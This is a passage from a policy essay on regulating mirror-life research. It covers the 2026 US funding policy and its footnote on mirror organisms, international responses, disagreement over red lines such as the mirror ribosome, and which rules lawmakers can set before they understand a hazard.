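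Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicines, which the body breaks down more slowly than ordinary ones. They would also let most research on synthetic cells continue. This compromise is reasonable, but once scientists can assemble an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, they could use the same method with mirror parts. Preventing that would depend mostly on the limits on genomes and proteins.

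### The response through 2026

Funders had not always seen mirror cells as a problem. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, totaling nearly $4 million, to design, build and "safely deploy" them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Some who signed the 2024 warning had themselves wanted to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

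International bodies have mostly asked for discussion. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can build a mirror organism. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) refers governments to its existing guidance on risky biology. Charo told the National Academies workshop in September 2025 that a UNESCO bioethics committee had drafted a call for a moratorium, but that nothing would enforce it.

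The United States has gone further. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, ends federal funding for experiments likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. According to a footnote, the first outcome "includes creation of mirror organisms".

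The footnote matters because the policy's general wording might not have covered mirror bacteria. Building one from synthetic parts doesn't obviously make an existing agent more harmful. The policy also defines a biological agent as something capable of causing harm, which nobody can demonstrate for an organism that doesn't exist. Officials who knew about mirror life could remove the doubt in one sentence. But the footnote covers only the finished organism, so a team that made a mirror genome for another purpose could argue that the ban didn't apply.

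The policy relies mainly on federal funding. Universities that receive it must also report risky work funded by others, but the government can only encourage wholly private laboratories to follow the rules, and it acknowledges that it would need a statute to stop them. Purely computational work generally remains legal, and an official group will monitor how AI is changing it. The government will review the policy at least every four years, which could be too late if the technology arrived within three years.

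No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the American policy could be too loose or too strict. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the policy's broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Most of this criticism concerns the seven general outcomes, which suggests that a narrow ban is easier to write once somebody has identified the hazard.

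### Doubts about the danger and the red line

Few scientists defend building a mirror bacterium. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, comes from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who says nearly everyone agrees. Scientists disagree about how likely the danger is and where research should stop.

Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that evidence about the threat was lacking and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. One thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. Nobody knows, for example, how well a mirror bacterium would compete for food with microbes that have adapted to their surroundings over billions of years. Researchers could safely answer some of the open questions about the threat by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror proteins.

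The most contested red line is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the cell's machine for making proteins, so a mirror version could make mirror proteins cheaply for drug research, but it might also provide much of what a mirror cell needs. One speaker suggested stopping before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, while another pointed out that major obstacles to a mirror cell could remain even after that step. The 2024 proposal did not name the ribosome separately. Even people who know the technology well have not agreed on the threshold.

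Charo warned about definitions too. Some early bans on human cloning defined it so badly that they also prohibited ordinary laboratory work. She argued that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. That argument is strong for gene editing, where the benefits could be large. It is weaker for mirror life, because other methods can supply most of the benefits, and because Adamala and colleagues say they would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life is not extraordinarily dangerous.

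Others, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, think the warning concerns too distant a hazard and suspect that focusing on it lets scientists avoid questions about risky virus research today. One of them, the cell biologist Stuart Newman, expects mirror organisms within about five years and worries that ordinary microbes with some mirror genes are already feasible. If Newman is right, a rule about complete mirror organisms would not cover the first dangerous microbes.

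### What lawmakers can fix at each stage

Parts of the response to mirror life could have been written without knowing anything about it. The American policy requires an independent review body, sets a target of 90 days for an ordinary review and 30 for an urgent one, and can bar violators from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Researchers who unexpectedly produce a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those deadlines and penalties would work for almost any organism. But nobody could have written the limits on mirror genomes and purchases of mirror nucleosides without a detailed account of how someone might build a mirror bacterium.

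Some rules fall in between because writing them requires knowing only the class of hazard. Decades ago, a legislature could have banned creating any self-replicating organism unless there was good evidence that something in nature or medicine could keep it in check. That rule would cover mirror bacteria without mentioning them. It would also cover some harmless organisms, so the legislature would need a quick way to exempt them.

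| What lawmakers know | What they can fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hazard | Who receives reports and who decides, deadlines, reserve money, access to records, protection for people who report, when powers expire | An office ready to receive Einstein's letter |
| The hazard class | Temporary bans, licensing, who has to prove safety, what happens if a deadline passes | No new self-replicating organism without evidence that something can stop it |
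| The technology | Numerical thresholds, technical standards, lists of materials, most exemptions | Limits on mirror genomes and on sales of their building blocks |

The line between what can and cannot be specified in advance is blurry. A law can state how much lead time a threshold must leave even if nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. A general duty to report "serious danger" need not name a hazard class, but people will follow it more reliably once they have examples. General defences such as clean air and reserve staff can also be prepared with little or no knowledge of the technology.

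### Whether procedure alone counts as regulation

A critic could object that the first row of the table contains hardly any regulation. It sets up offices and deadlines but doesn't forbid any experiments, so a government could pass all of it and feel prepared while a laboratory legally built something terrible.

However, some of those rules bind private people. Doctors in England must report a death of unknown cause to a coroner, who can order an examination of the body. That duty applies without anyone having to name a poison beforehand. A laboratory could have a similar duty to report an unexplained infection or a culture that grew where it should not have, and to keep the samples. This would be ordinary, enforceable regulation, although it would apply only after something unusual had happened.

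Procedure can also take up much of a government's response time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government responding to a new hazard takes 30 months to create an office, find money and obtain legal powers, then another 18 to work out technical limits. If it completes the first part in advance, it still needs 18 months, during which research at ten times today's pace would make 15 years' worth of progress. A temporary ban on the hazard class could apply while specialists write the limits.

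Procedure is not enough when the first release could be irreversible. For mirror bacteria, a government needs at least a rule for the hazard class, and the rule is useful only if somebody recognises that a new organism belongs to that class. The WHO notes that scientists had talked informally about the risks of mirror life for decades before anyone assessed them thoroughly. A funder could have required an independent assessment of any new kind of self-replicating organism before paying for it. The reviewers of the 2019 grants might still have been sceptical, as most of the 38 scientists were at first, but somebody would have had to examine the danger five years earlier.
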